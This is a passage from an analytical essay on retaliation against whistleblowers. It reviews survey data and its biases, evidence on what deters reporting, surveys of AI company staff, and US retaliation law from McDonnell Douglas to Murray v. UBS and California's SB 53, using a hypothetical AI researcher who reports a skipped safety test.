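| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023 wave | The same, in 42 countries | Perceived retaliation after any of their reports | 46% in the median country |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 survey | Federal employees identified as the source of a report | Reprisal or threat of reprisal by management | 36% |
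| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | Harassment, dismissal, death threats and other harms | 57–67% |
| Dey and colleagues | People who sued under the False Claims Act | Any retaliation described in the lawsuit | About 79% |
| Dyck and colleagues | About 17 named employees who exposed large frauds | Dismissal, forced resignation or altered duties | 82% |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference between the top and bottom of the table probably arises because cases of retaliation are more likely to become public. Someone who has lost her job is much more likely to sue or talk to a reporter than someone whose manager thanked her. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 200 of them, or 20 percent, suffer retaliation. Suppose also that 30 percent of those 200 cases become public, but only 2.5 percent of the other 800. A researcher who collects the public cases will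 find 60 people who suffered retaliation and 20 who did not, and will calculate a rate of 75 percent.

The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely a case is to become public if there was retaliation. In this example it is 12 times as likely (30 percent against 2.5 percent), so the odds of retaliation among public cases are 12 times the true odds: 3 to 1 instead of 1 to 4. If retaliation also made Beri and Baker's cases 12 times as likely to become known, the true rate behind their 57 to 67 percent would be about 10 to 14 percent. If it made them only three times as likely, the true rate would be about 30 to 40 percent. Nobody seems to have measured this multiplier, so we can't infer much from the study about ordinary reporters. Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias toward famous cases and that they included only people whose tips succeeded.

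Dyck and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. People who speak up presumably expected it to be worth the trouble, so a sample of whistleblowers leaves out those who kept quiet because they expected severe punishment. This doesn't cancel the publicity effect, since it concerns what would have happened to people who never reported. But it means that even an accurate retaliation rate among people who reported could understate the risk for an employee who fears retaliation and is deciding whether to report.

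Survey respondents also have to guess at their employers' motives. An employee usually knows that she missed a promotion, but not why. The Merit Systems Protection Board lists managers' poor communication of their real motives as one possible reason so many employees perceive reprisals. Conversely, some victims will believe a convincing pretext and report that they suffered no retaliation. How readily people suspect their employers may also vary a lot between countries. In the survey that PR Newswire reported in 2018, the share who said they had suffered retaliation ranged from 29 percent in China to 74 percent in India, and employers' behavior probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

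Records avoid some of this guesswork, though they show what happened to a person afterward rather than why. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar people who had held similar positions at the same company, and found that the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower (about $5,500 to $6,500) one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. They estimated income from the median for each person's neighborhood, a crude measure that would miss a pay cut that didn't force anyone to move. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the loss, and managers did not appear to lose much.

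That loss is real but smaller than the lawsuits alone would suggest, and it doesn't fit well with the common belief that whistleblowing ends careers. Dey and colleagues also traced 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average they found new work within about a year, and 52 percent moved to a job at least as good as their old one. People whose careers collapsed are less likely to keep such a profile up to date, so this result probably overstates how well whistleblowers fare.

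The samples also differ in where people reported wrongdoing. Most of the federal employees who reported it told a supervisor or a coworker, and fewer than 1 percent of those who saw wrongdoing told the news media. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went outside the organization, and at least 83 percent of the final ones did. Employers usually have a stronger motive to retaliate against an outside report because it threatens them more. But people also go outside because they were punished or ignored when they reported internally. The higher retaliation rates among external whistleblowers therefore don't prove that going outside causes more retaliation. Testing that would require following people from their first report.

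Much of what employees call retaliation would not support a legal claim. Among federal employees who described reprisals in 2010, the most common complaint was being shunned by coworkers or managers (64 percent), and half said they had received a poor performance appraisal. The law on federal whistleblowers covers appraisals but not shunning, and the Supreme Court's test in the *Burlington* case also excludes petty slights. The same agency's results can also vary widely with the question asked. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* reports that perceptions of reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1 percent in 2010 to 14.3 percent in 2016. The 2010 figure is less than a quarter of the 36 percent above, apparently because it is a share of a much larger group of employees.

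The board's 36 percent is probably the best single estimate of how often employees suffer retaliation when their managers know they made a report, because it comes from a large random sample with a known response rate. It may be too low for the private sector, where most people cannot appeal a dismissal to an agency like the board.

### Whether fear of retaliation keeps people quiet

Many employees say fear of retaliation keeps them from reporting wrongdoing. Among US workers who saw wrongdoing but did not report it, 46 percent gave this fear as a reason in a 2011 survey, according to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. In May 2026 the employment law firm Outten & Golden published *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point*, a survey of more than 1,000 Americans in which a third of workers feared negative consequences if they reported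 misconduct. The firm represents people with such fears, so it had an interest in the result. People's own explanations for staying silent are also hard to take at face value, because fear is a more respectable excuse than not caring.

Stronger evidence comes from large increases in unemployment benefits, which Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*. Higher benefits make dismissal easier to survive but don't make a factory more dangerous. If fear of dismissal had been keeping workers quiet, complaints should rise when benefits do. Workers did file more safety complaints with the regulator about individual facilities when benefits rose.

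At least some of the additional complaints that came with generous benefits were about real hazards, since the violations and penalties that followed also increased. The increase in complaints appeared mainly at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. This pattern would be harder to explain if the increase came from some other change in the economy at the same time.

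A cut in unemployment benefits seems to have deterred some workers from reporting sexual harassment. Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, found that the selectivity of sexual harassment charges rose by more than 30 percent after North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance program by 50 percent following the Great Recession. The charges that people still filed were stronger on average, as we would expect if those with less evidence decided that complaining had become too risky.

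Neither study involves people like AI researchers, for whom unemployment benefits would be a small sum. People at AI companies are probably also more likely to report wrongdoing when losing their job would hurt them less, but the loss that matters to them may be unvested stock or a visa.

Money can also encourage people to report wrongdoing. Rewards under the False Claims Act are available only when the government is the victim, which makes them common in healthcare and rare elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds in their sample but only 14 percent of those in industries without such rewards. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that when appeals-court decisions made the rewards more attractive, more people sued and the government joined a larger share of the lawsuits.

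In the 2010 survey, however, 97 percent of federal employees said danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report, and only 16 percent said the same of a cash award. The Merit Systems Protection Board concluded that employees cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about any unpleasant consequence to themselves. That conclusion is plausible, though people no doubt make themselves look better in such answers. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblower programs or doubt that a regulator will investigate. Protection from retaliation would not help much with either problem.

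### What surveys show about AI companies

There is no reliable figure for how often AI companies retaliate. The closest surveys deal with fear, silence or company policy. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study which found that AI workers keep safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they fear for their reputations. The reported figure is 82 percent. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't measure retaliation or even fear of retaliation, since an engineer can worry about looking foolish in front of her colleagues without expecting anyone to punish her. "AI workers" is also a much larger group than the staff of the few companies that build frontier models.

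AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, worked with Coventry University to develop a survey of how insiders experience and disclose concerns about risk, but it uses the answers for its own strategy and research and does not compare companies. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes interviews with current and former employees of frontier companies. The interviews suggest that many don't know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One interviewee found it uncomfortable even to ask about the system. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using the official channels. A few interviews can't establish how common such views are, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower group.

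In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, AI companies answered questions about their own reporting channels. One company listed only its human resources department and direct disclosure to an authority. Another listed six channels, including board members and an independent third party. The institute also asked whether former employees and contractors had fewer channels or weaker protection against retaliation. These answers describe what a company offers on paper, which does little for an employee who has never heard of the channel or is afraid to ask about it.

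A reliable survey would have to include former employees, ask everyone whether they made a report and only then about retaliation, and keep the answers from the employer. Even then, the number of people who had made reports would be small. If 40 people at one company had reported a safety concern and 10 of them had suffered retaliation, the measured rate would be 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 14 to 40 percent. Pooling several companies would narrow the interval, but the combined rate would not show whether one company was much worse than the others.

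## How courts test an employer's stated reason

Someone answering a survey can guess why her employer punished her, but a court has to decide the question, usually without direct evidence. Federal courts mostly do this with a three-step form of burden-shifting that comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a race discrimination case. They later extended it to retaliation claims under Title VII and several other statutes, and many state courts use it when an employee says a dismissal violated public policy. (Sarbanes-Oxley and similar whistleblower laws use the easier contributing-factor rule instead.)

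Suppose a researcher at an AI company reports that her team skipped a required safety test. Thirty days later the company dismisses her, and its stated reason is that she forwarded two internal files to a personal account, which she did. The company had earlier caught five of her colleagues doing the same thing, and it dismissed three and kept two. Assume that some law protects her report and that the ordinary rules described here apply to it.

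### The three steps

The aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic. In protest, he helped block the roads to its plant at rush hour. When the company advertised for mechanics the following summer, he applied, and it turned him down because of the blockade.

The employee must first present a prima facie case, which means enough evidence to require a response from the employer. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for the job, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. In a retaliation case, the employee must instead show protected activity, an adverse action and some evidence of a link between them. This is a light burden. A gap of 30 days between the researcher's report and her dismissal would probably be enough, provided that whoever dismissed her knew about the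 report.

The employer must then give a lawful reason, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone at this stage. It needs some admissible evidence of the reason, such as a manager's testimony, and the reason must be clear and specific enough for the employee to answer. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). It rejected an appeals court's rule that a Texas agency had to prove its reasons by a preponderance of the evidence, and prove that the people it hired were better qualified than the woman who was suing. "She sent two internal files to a personal account" would be specific enough, but a bare statement that the company no longer trusted her might be too vague.

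At the third step, the employee must prove that the stated reason is a pretext and that the employer was really retaliating. Green had a chance to prove this after the Supreme Court sent his case back, but he lost.

Few of these cases reach a jury. The company usually asks for summary judgment, a ruling before trial that no reasonable jury could find for the employee, and the two sides then argue mostly about the third step. Sandra Sperino, a discrimination law scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*, thinks the second step already favors employers at this stage, because judges give real legal weight to an explanation the employer has not fully proved.

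### When the stated reason is false

An employee can prove that the employer's stated reason is false and still lose. A Missouri halfway house fired Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, in 1984, supposedly for breaking rules. The trial judge didn't believe that explanation. The halfway house had punished no other supervisor for violations by subordinates, it had overlooked worse conduct by Hicks's colleagues, and a manager had provoked the quarrel it cited as the final cause for firing him. The judge still ruled against Hicks, because Hicks had proved that there was a campaign to get rid of him but not that the motive was race rather than personal dislike.

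In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an employee who disproves the employer's stated reasons doesn't automatically win, as an appeals court had thought. A judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to. The dissenters objected that employees would have to disprove reasons the employer had never given, and that this rewards employers who lie. The majority answered that Title VII forbids discrimination and doesn't make lying about a dismissal unlawful in itself. The dissenters had a point about fairness, but the majority's rule follows from at-will employment, under which personal dislike is a lawful reason to fire someone.

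Some appeals courts read *Hicks* as requiring separate evidence of bias on top of a false explanation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, was fired, according to his company, for keeping inaccurate attendance records. He gave the jury good evidence that his records were accurate and that the time clock was faulty, and he won. An appeals court threw out the verdict, but the Supreme Court restored it. The justices reasoned that an employer knows better than anyone why it fired someone, so if it gives a false reason, a jury can fairly suspect that it is hiding an unlawful one. They allowed exceptions, such as when the record plainly shows another lawful motive.

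Both cases help the researcher less than she might hope, because the accusation against her is true. She has to show that the company would not normally have fired someone for what she did.

### The evidence that shows pretext

The best evidence that an employer's stated reason is a pretext is usually how the company treated comparators, meaning colleagues who did much the same thing. In McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green, a race discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court said Green could use evidence that the company had kept white employees who committed acts of comparable seriousness. Courts differ on how close the match must be. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, requires comparators to be similar "in all material respects".

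The evidence about the researcher's five colleagues could support either side. The two who stayed help her case if they sent themselves equally sensitive files and answered to the same manager, but not much if they sent harmless files such as holiday schedules. Her lawyer should also find out whether any of the three whom the company dismissed had raised a safety concern first. If all three had and the other two hadn't, a record that looked like ordinary enforcement would become strong evidence of retaliation.

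Many employees can pass the first step by relying on timing, but timing is rarely enough for the third. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court said that the gap must be "very close" if an employee relies on timing alone, and it cited decisions that had rejected gaps of three and four months. An employer that was already planning to act may also go ahead after a complaint. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented a university employee named Licinio, says he lost his retaliation case despite suspicious timing, a clean performance record and a university representative's admission about why it had demoted him. This is his lawyers' account, and the courts evidently found the evidence less convincing. For the researcher, the day the company found the emails may matter more than the 30 days.

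An explanation that changes can also suggest pretext, because people who know the real reason have no need to invent a new one. But courts distinguish contradicting an earlier explanation from adding detail to it. The company contradicts itself if it tells the researcher that it is cutting her position, then tells the court six months later that she mishandled files. It adds detail if it tells her she "mishandled information" and later names the two files. OpenAI's explanation to Korbak could be either, depending on whether the company had other violations in mind when it fired him.

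Departures from procedure are weaker evidence of pretext unless the procedure was firm. If the company's handbook promises a warning for a first offense and everyone else got one, the company needs to explain why it didn't warn the researcher. A company that has always handled discipline case by case can say that it did so here too. Young AI companies may benefit from this, since a court can hardly fault an employer for departing from rules it had not yet written. But without written rules, it is also harder for the company to argue that the employee clearly broke one.

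Missing records are the hardest to interpret. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant messages, and if it loses them, a court can let the jury assume they would have hurt its case. In federal court, a judge can allow this for electronic records only after finding that the company destroyed them on purpose to keep them from the other side. Carelessness leads to milder remedies. If managers discussed the researcher in chats that delete themselves after a week, much depends on whether they left that setting on after her lawyer wrote to them. Employees have the same duty, so someone who plans to sue should turn off disappearing messages on her own phone.

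Courts also disagree about whether an employee can win by adding up evidence of this kind without disproving the stated reason. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* describes a December 2025 decision, *Ismael v. Roundtree*, about a deputy sheriff who complained of racial harassment. His department said it fired him for using a patrol car to look for work at another police force, a charge he said it had invented. The trial judge ruled against him because he had not shown that the stated reason was both false and a cover for retaliation. The Eleventh Circuit reversed and told the judge to consider whether all the circumstantial evidence together formed a "convincing mosaic" from which a jury could infer retaliation. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected the mosaic as a separate legal test in 2016.

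### Honest mistakes and biased managers

Large companies often rely on an internal inquiry when they fire someone for misconduct. Suppose a company fires a researcher because an access log shows she forwarded documents, but the log is wrong and she forwarded nothing. Most federal appeals courts follow some form of the honest belief rule, under which the company can still win if the person who fired her sincerely believed the log.

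The Seventh Circuit's version favors employers because it accepts even a foolish belief if it is honest. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, requires the employer to show that it made a reasonably informed decision based on specific facts it had at the time. The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds, because a careless inquiry is some evidence that the employer didn't care whether the accusation was true. If the investigators never asked the researcher about the emails, or ignored a technician who told them the log was unreliable, a jury might doubt that they believed the accusation.

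Sometimes the person who fires an employee is honest but has relied on someone who is not. Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and Army reservist, had two supervisors who resented his time on military duty. One gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that Staub said did not exist. The other later reported that Staub had violated the warning. The head of human resources, who had no grudge against reservists, looked through his file and fired him. Staub complained that a supervisor had made up the original charge, but the head of human resources did not ask that supervisor about it.

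In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of unlawful bias, intends to get an employee punished, and helps bring about the punishment in a reasonably direct way. This is called the "cat's paw" theory, or biased-subordinate liability. The hospital argued that an independent review by human resources should protect it from liability, but the Court held that a review does so only if it finds grounds for the dismissal unrelated to the biased supervisor's accusation. The Court did not decide whether an employer is liable when the biased person is a coworker with no authority over the employee. That question could matter at AI companies, where a colleague on another team might report someone to security.

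*Staub* limits the honest belief rule. If the researcher's director invented the emails because he was angry about her report, the company isn't protected just because the human resources officer sincerely believed him. Her actual case is harder because she did send the emails. Suppose the director told security, "You should look at her account," and security found two of them. The company can argue that the violation justified the dismissal, whoever gave the tip. She can reply that nobody would have looked without the tip, and that the director gave it because she had reported the skipped test. *Staub* does not clearly settle this, partly because Staub denied the misconduct he was accused of, which the researcher can't do.

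### Mixed motives and but-for cause

The researcher's managers may have been angry about her report and also genuinely bothered by the emails. The Supreme Court dealt with such mixed motives in *Mt. Healthy*, the case about Doyle, the Ohio teacher. Once Doyle had shown that his call to the radio station was a substantial or motivating factor, the school board had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have let him go anyway. This is a heavier burden than under *Burdine*, where the employer only has to state a reason. The board met that burden, and Doyle lost.

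Congress wrote a version of this approach into Title VII in 1991. An employee who proves that race or sex was a motivating factor wins a ruling against the employer, but she gets no damages or reinstatement if the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway.

In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court held five to four that an employee claiming retaliation under Title VII must prove that the complaint was a but-for cause, meaning that the employer would not have acted without it. Naiel Nassar, a doctor of Middle Eastern descent, wrote a resignation letter accusing his supervisor at the university of bias. He had arranged to keep working at an affiliated hospital, but a senior colleague angered by the letter objected to the hospital's offer, and the hospital withdrew it. The university said the colleague was enforcing an agreement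 that reserved such posts for its own faculty. A jury awarded Nassar more than $3 million, later reduced under a legal cap, but the Supreme Court set aside the judgment.

The majority in *Nassar* worried that employees who see a dismissal coming would make baseless complaints to protect themselves. It noted that retaliation charges filed with the federal discrimination agency had nearly doubled in 15 years, to over 31,000 in 2012. That growth is poor evidence for the majority's concern, since more retaliation would produce it just as easily. The dissenters thought people would stop reporting discrimination if the law protected them less against retaliation than against the discrimination itself. But *Nassar* still governs retaliation claims under Title VII, and courts tend to read other statutes that forbid punishing someone "because of" a report the same way.

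A but-for cause need not be the only cause. If the company would have tolerated either the emails or the report alone, but not both, each is a but-for cause and the researcher wins. But she has to prove that this is what happened. If we treat the company's record of dismissing three people out of five as a 60 percent chance that it would have dismissed her anyway, and the rest of the evidence doesn't change that figure, the chance that she would have kept her job if she had said nothing is 40 percent. She needs more than 50 percent, so her claim fails. She gets nothing, rather than 40 percent of her losses, even if she can prove that her managers were furious about the report.

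These percentages are only illustrative. Juries don't calculate this way, and five cases are too few to establish a rate. By the usual statistical methods, three dismissals out of five are compatible with a true rate between about 15 and 95 percent.

The result also depends heavily on which colleagues count as comparators. If two of the three dismissed colleagues had sent themselves model weights, they would no longer be good comparators, leaving one dismissal among the three remaining comparators. The chance that the company would have dismissed the researcher anyway would fall to 33 percent, and she would win.

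The 60 percent estimate also assumes that the company would have found her emails without her report. If the report led the company to search her account, and it had only an even chance of finding the emails otherwise, the chance of dismissal without the report falls to 30 percent. She would win on those numbers if the court accepted the argument.

If the company's account is 60 percent likely to be true, the employee would lose even if the company had the burden of proof, as in *Mt. Healthy*, because it would need only a preponderance of the evidence. The burden matters more when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, because the side with the burden then loses.

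### Doubts about the framework

Several judges want to abandon the *McDonnell Douglas* steps. In March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, the case of a California fire chief who said his city had fired him because of his religion. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented and wrote that the Court had made up the test "out of whole cloth." He added that the test confuses lower courts and leaves out some ways of proving discrimination.

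The two justices repeated the criticism that June in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said a state agency had passed her over for a promotion in favor of a lesbian candidate, then demoted her and given her old job to a gay man. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting discrimination against a majority group. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out that requirement and assumed, without deciding, that the three steps were sound. Thomas and Gorsuch agreed with the result but would drop the steps, at least at summary judgment, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SCOTUS rejects heightened burden for reverse discrimination claims*. One of their reasons is that an employee at that stage should only have to show that a jury could reasonably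 believe her, but the steps can push judges into making her prove her case before trial.

No majority has taken up the idea. The Court declined to hear a challenge in December 2025, then Licinio's in January 2026 and another in May, as Mealey's reported in *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026). In October it declined another, described in Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*. The McDonnell Douglas framework was therefore still in force in early December 2026.

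Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2* reports that in one of the 2026 petitions, lawyers for an Ohio man named William Shelton also asked whether an employee at the third step has to disprove the employer's reason at all. This narrower issue matters more to the researcher, because she can't deny that she sent the emails. Appeals courts are deeply split on it, according to Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*. A judge who requires her to disprove the reason might end her case before trial, while one who follows *Ismael* would let a jury consider the timing, the two colleagues who kept their jobs and her managers' reaction to the report.

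If the Supreme Court dropped the framework, *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that judges would dismiss far fewer cases at summary judgment and that more would settle or go to trial. The researcher would gain bargaining power, since a trial is expensive and would expose the company's internal messages. The but-for requirement would survive, however, because it comes from the Court's reading of the statute. She would still lose if the jury also thought there was a 60 percent chance that the company would have fired her anyway.

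## The contributing-factor standard and the employer's burden

Under many federal whistleblower statutes, and under California's, the researcher would probably win that case. She would have to prove only that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even without the report (the same-action defense).

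### From federal employees to banks

Congress first adopted this rule for federal employees. In the 1980s, a federal employee who said her agency had punished her for a disclosure faced roughly the test that the Supreme Court had used for Doyle, the Ohio teacher. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 changed both steps of that test in the employee's favor. The employee now had to show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor, which the bill's sponsors defined as any factor that, alone or with others, "tends to affect in any way" the outcome. The agency then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

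The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal personnel cases, adopted the sponsors' definition in *Marano v. Department of Justice* (1993). The next year Congress allowed federal employees to prove contribution just by showing that the official who acted against them knew of the disclosure and acted reasonably soon afterward.

Private employers first came under the rule in 1992, when Congress amended the law that protects whistleblowers in nuclear power. Aviation followed in 2000 with a statute known as AIR21. Two years later, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Sarbanes-Oxley adopted AIR21's burdens of proof by cross-reference. A court decision in a Sarbanes-Oxley case can therefore affect aviation workers too. When Trevor Murray's case against the bank UBS reached the U.S. Supreme Court, trade groups for the railroad, airline and securities industries filed briefs.

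### What each side has to prove

At the first step, the employee must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that her report contributed to the adverse action. The report need not have been the main reason, or even an important one. She also doesn't have to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, so she can still win if she did what the employer accuses her of. The researcher, for example, can admit that she sent the emails.

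This step is still harder than the first step of *McDonnell Douglas*, because the employee has to persuade the judge or jury rather than just offer enough evidence to require a response. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in the department's whistleblower cases, issued conflicting decisions for several years about whether a judge could consider the employer's reasons at this stage. In *Palmer v. Canadian National Railway* (2016), the board decided that a judge could. That seems right, since it is hard to decide whether a report contributed to a dismissal while ignoring the employer's evidence about why the dismissal happened. But the board added that if the judge believes both the report and the employer's reason played a part, the employee has won the first step.

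The employer then has to prove that it would have dismissed the employee even without the report. Showing that its rules allowed the dismissal isn't enough, because almost every company's rules allow it to dismiss almost anyone.

### Murray v. UBS

UBS hired Murray in 2011 to write research on commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds backed by loans on business property. Securities regulations required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. In December 2011 he told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that traders were pressing him to slant the reports to help their business. In January 2012 he told Schumacher that the pressure was getting worse. Schumacher told him to keep the trading desk happy. UBS dismissed Murray about a month after the second complaint, saying it was cutting jobs to save money.

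Schumacher had recently given Murray a strong performance review. But two days before the January complaint, he suggested to his own boss that UBS dismiss Murray or move him to the trading desk, where he would no longer have to be objective. The desk did not want him. Judge Myrna Pérez recounts these events in her dissent from *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The dates help both sides a little, because the January complaint came too late to have caused the suggestion but the December complaint could have caused it. Moving an analyst out of a job that required independence also looks like a response to his complaint about independence.

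In 2017 a jury found that Murray's complaints had contributed to his dismissal and that UBS had not proved it would have dismissed him anyway. He won $903,300. The trial court called the case one of the closest it had seen.

The Second Circuit threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in February 2024. UBS had argued that the word "discriminate" in Sarbanes-Oxley requires some hostility toward the whistleblower, but the Court said that it normally means treating someone differently. A bank that treats an employee worse because he reported fraud has therefore broken the law, even if his managers like him and think he would be happier elsewhere. The Court also reasoned that a separate intent requirement would defeat the purpose of the two steps, which exist because intent is hard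 to prove directly. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, added that an employee must still show intent to discriminate, by which he meant that Murray had to prove UBS treated him differently because of what he said, but not that anyone was hostile to him.

UBS also challenged the jury instructions. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray, which is nearly the definition from 1989. In February 2025 the Second Circuit held by two votes to one that this was wrong, and it threw out the verdict again. The majority said "tended to" might have led jurors to ask whether whistleblowing generally gets people fired, instead of whether it helped get Murray fired. It also objected that "affect in any way" covers effects that have nothing to do with causing a dismissal. For example, if a company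 decides to fire someone for poor work, then remembers that he had made a report and asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit, the report has affected how the dismissal happened without contributing to it.

Pérez thought that no reasonable juror would have made either mistake, and the evidence about this jury supports her. During deliberations the jurors sent the judge a note asking whether the only role that counted was that of the person with the final say, or whether they should also consider people who had contributed informally or had declined to fight for Murray. People who ask that are thinking about why UBS dismissed Murray, and nothing in the note suggests they were thinking about whistleblowers in general. In reply, the judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's complaints had affected the decision because of those complaints.

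The majority was more convincing about the statute, since a "contributing" factor in ordinary English is one that helps bring something about. But one of its supporting arguments is weak. It said the broader definition came from cases about federal employees, whose statute is more generous because of the shortcut based on knowledge and timing. Congress added that shortcut a year after the Federal Circuit adopted the definition, so the shortcut can't be the reason for the definition.

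Murray asked the Supreme Court to restore his award, and UBS (2025) repeated in its opposing brief that the instruction was too broad. The Court declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). In February 2026 the trial judge ordered a full retrial, and on March 12 she dismissed the case because the parties had settled in principle, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026). Murray had first sued in 2012, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026), and after 14 years his wins before a jury and the Supreme Court had not produced a final judgment in his favor.

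The 2024 ruling applies nationwide, but the 2025 one binds only federal courts in the Second Circuit's three states. Other appeals courts have used the broader definition, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore most of the leading AI companies. The two definitions will usually lead to the same result. If a jury believes that anger about a report made managers more willing to fire someone, the report was a contributing factor under either definition.

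### How courts test the same-action defense

For federal employees, courts usually assess a same-action defense using three factors from *Carr v. Social Security Administration*, a 1999 Federal Circuit decision. They consider how strong the agency's evidence for its action was, how strong a motive the officials involved had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers.

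The factors would not all favor the same side in the researcher's case. The company has very strong evidence that she sent two files to a personal account, but whether that was a serious breach depends on what the files contained. Her managers had a fairly strong motive to retaliate if they were responsible for skipping the safety test, and a weak one if another department had skipped it. The company's treatment of colleagues who did the same thing is mixed evidence, since it dismissed three of the five.

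The case of Robert Whitmore shows how much the third factor can matter. Whitmore, a longtime OSHA official, had said publicly that his agency let employers undercount workplace injuries. The Labor Department fired him after confrontations with a supervisor. In 2012 the Federal Circuit ordered a new hearing, partly because the Merit Systems Protection Board had been too quick to reject a comparison with a coworker who had also behaved badly but kept his job. The court said that employees used for comparison need not be virtually identical to the whistleblower. It added that an agency with no comparable cases does not lose for that reason alone, but an agency that has such evidence and fails to produce it risks losing.

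Both points would help at AI companies if courts applied them there. A company that has never had a similar breach could still rely on the strength of its evidence and its lack of a motive to retaliate, but one that has had 20 such breaches could not present only the three that ended in dismissal.

The Administrative Review Board asks similar questions in private-sector cases. In a 2014 decision in a dispute between James Speegle, a painter, and a nuclear contractor, it told judges to consider how significant the employee's misconduct was on its own, whether the evidence shows that the employer would have acted on it, and which facts would have been different without the protected activity. The last factor would help the researcher if her report led the company to search her account.

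### California's rule

California adopted the same two steps in 2003 as section 1102.6 of its Labor Code. That section applies to claims under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations. Many courts still used *McDonnell Douglas* for years afterward.

The California Supreme Court ended that practice in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through Lowe's, a hardware chain. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and ordered the mistinting to stop, but it left the supervisor in charge of Lawson. The company later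 fired Lawson, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled against him before trial because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext.

The California Supreme Court held unanimously that the employee didn't have to satisfy the *McDonnell Douglas* test. It reasoned that the test is meant to identify a single true reason for a dismissal, while section 1102.6 allows for several. An employee whose sales really were poor can win if his complaint also contributed to his dismissal, unless the employer proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for the sales alone.

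SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, repeats these steps almost word for word. Its version applies when a covered employee (roughly, someone whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents) reports a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that section 1102.6 also applies when any employee reports a violation of SB 53 itself. The burdens of proof are therefore the same for both kinds of report.

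### The 90-day presumption

The position is less clear for another California rule that helps employees. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), which took effect in January 2024, a court presumes in the employee's favor if the employer punishes her within 90 days of certain protected activity. The employer can rebut this with evidence of another reason. The bill's author said the state's Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90 percent of retaliation complaints in the most recent report, and blamed the difficulty of proving an employer's motive.

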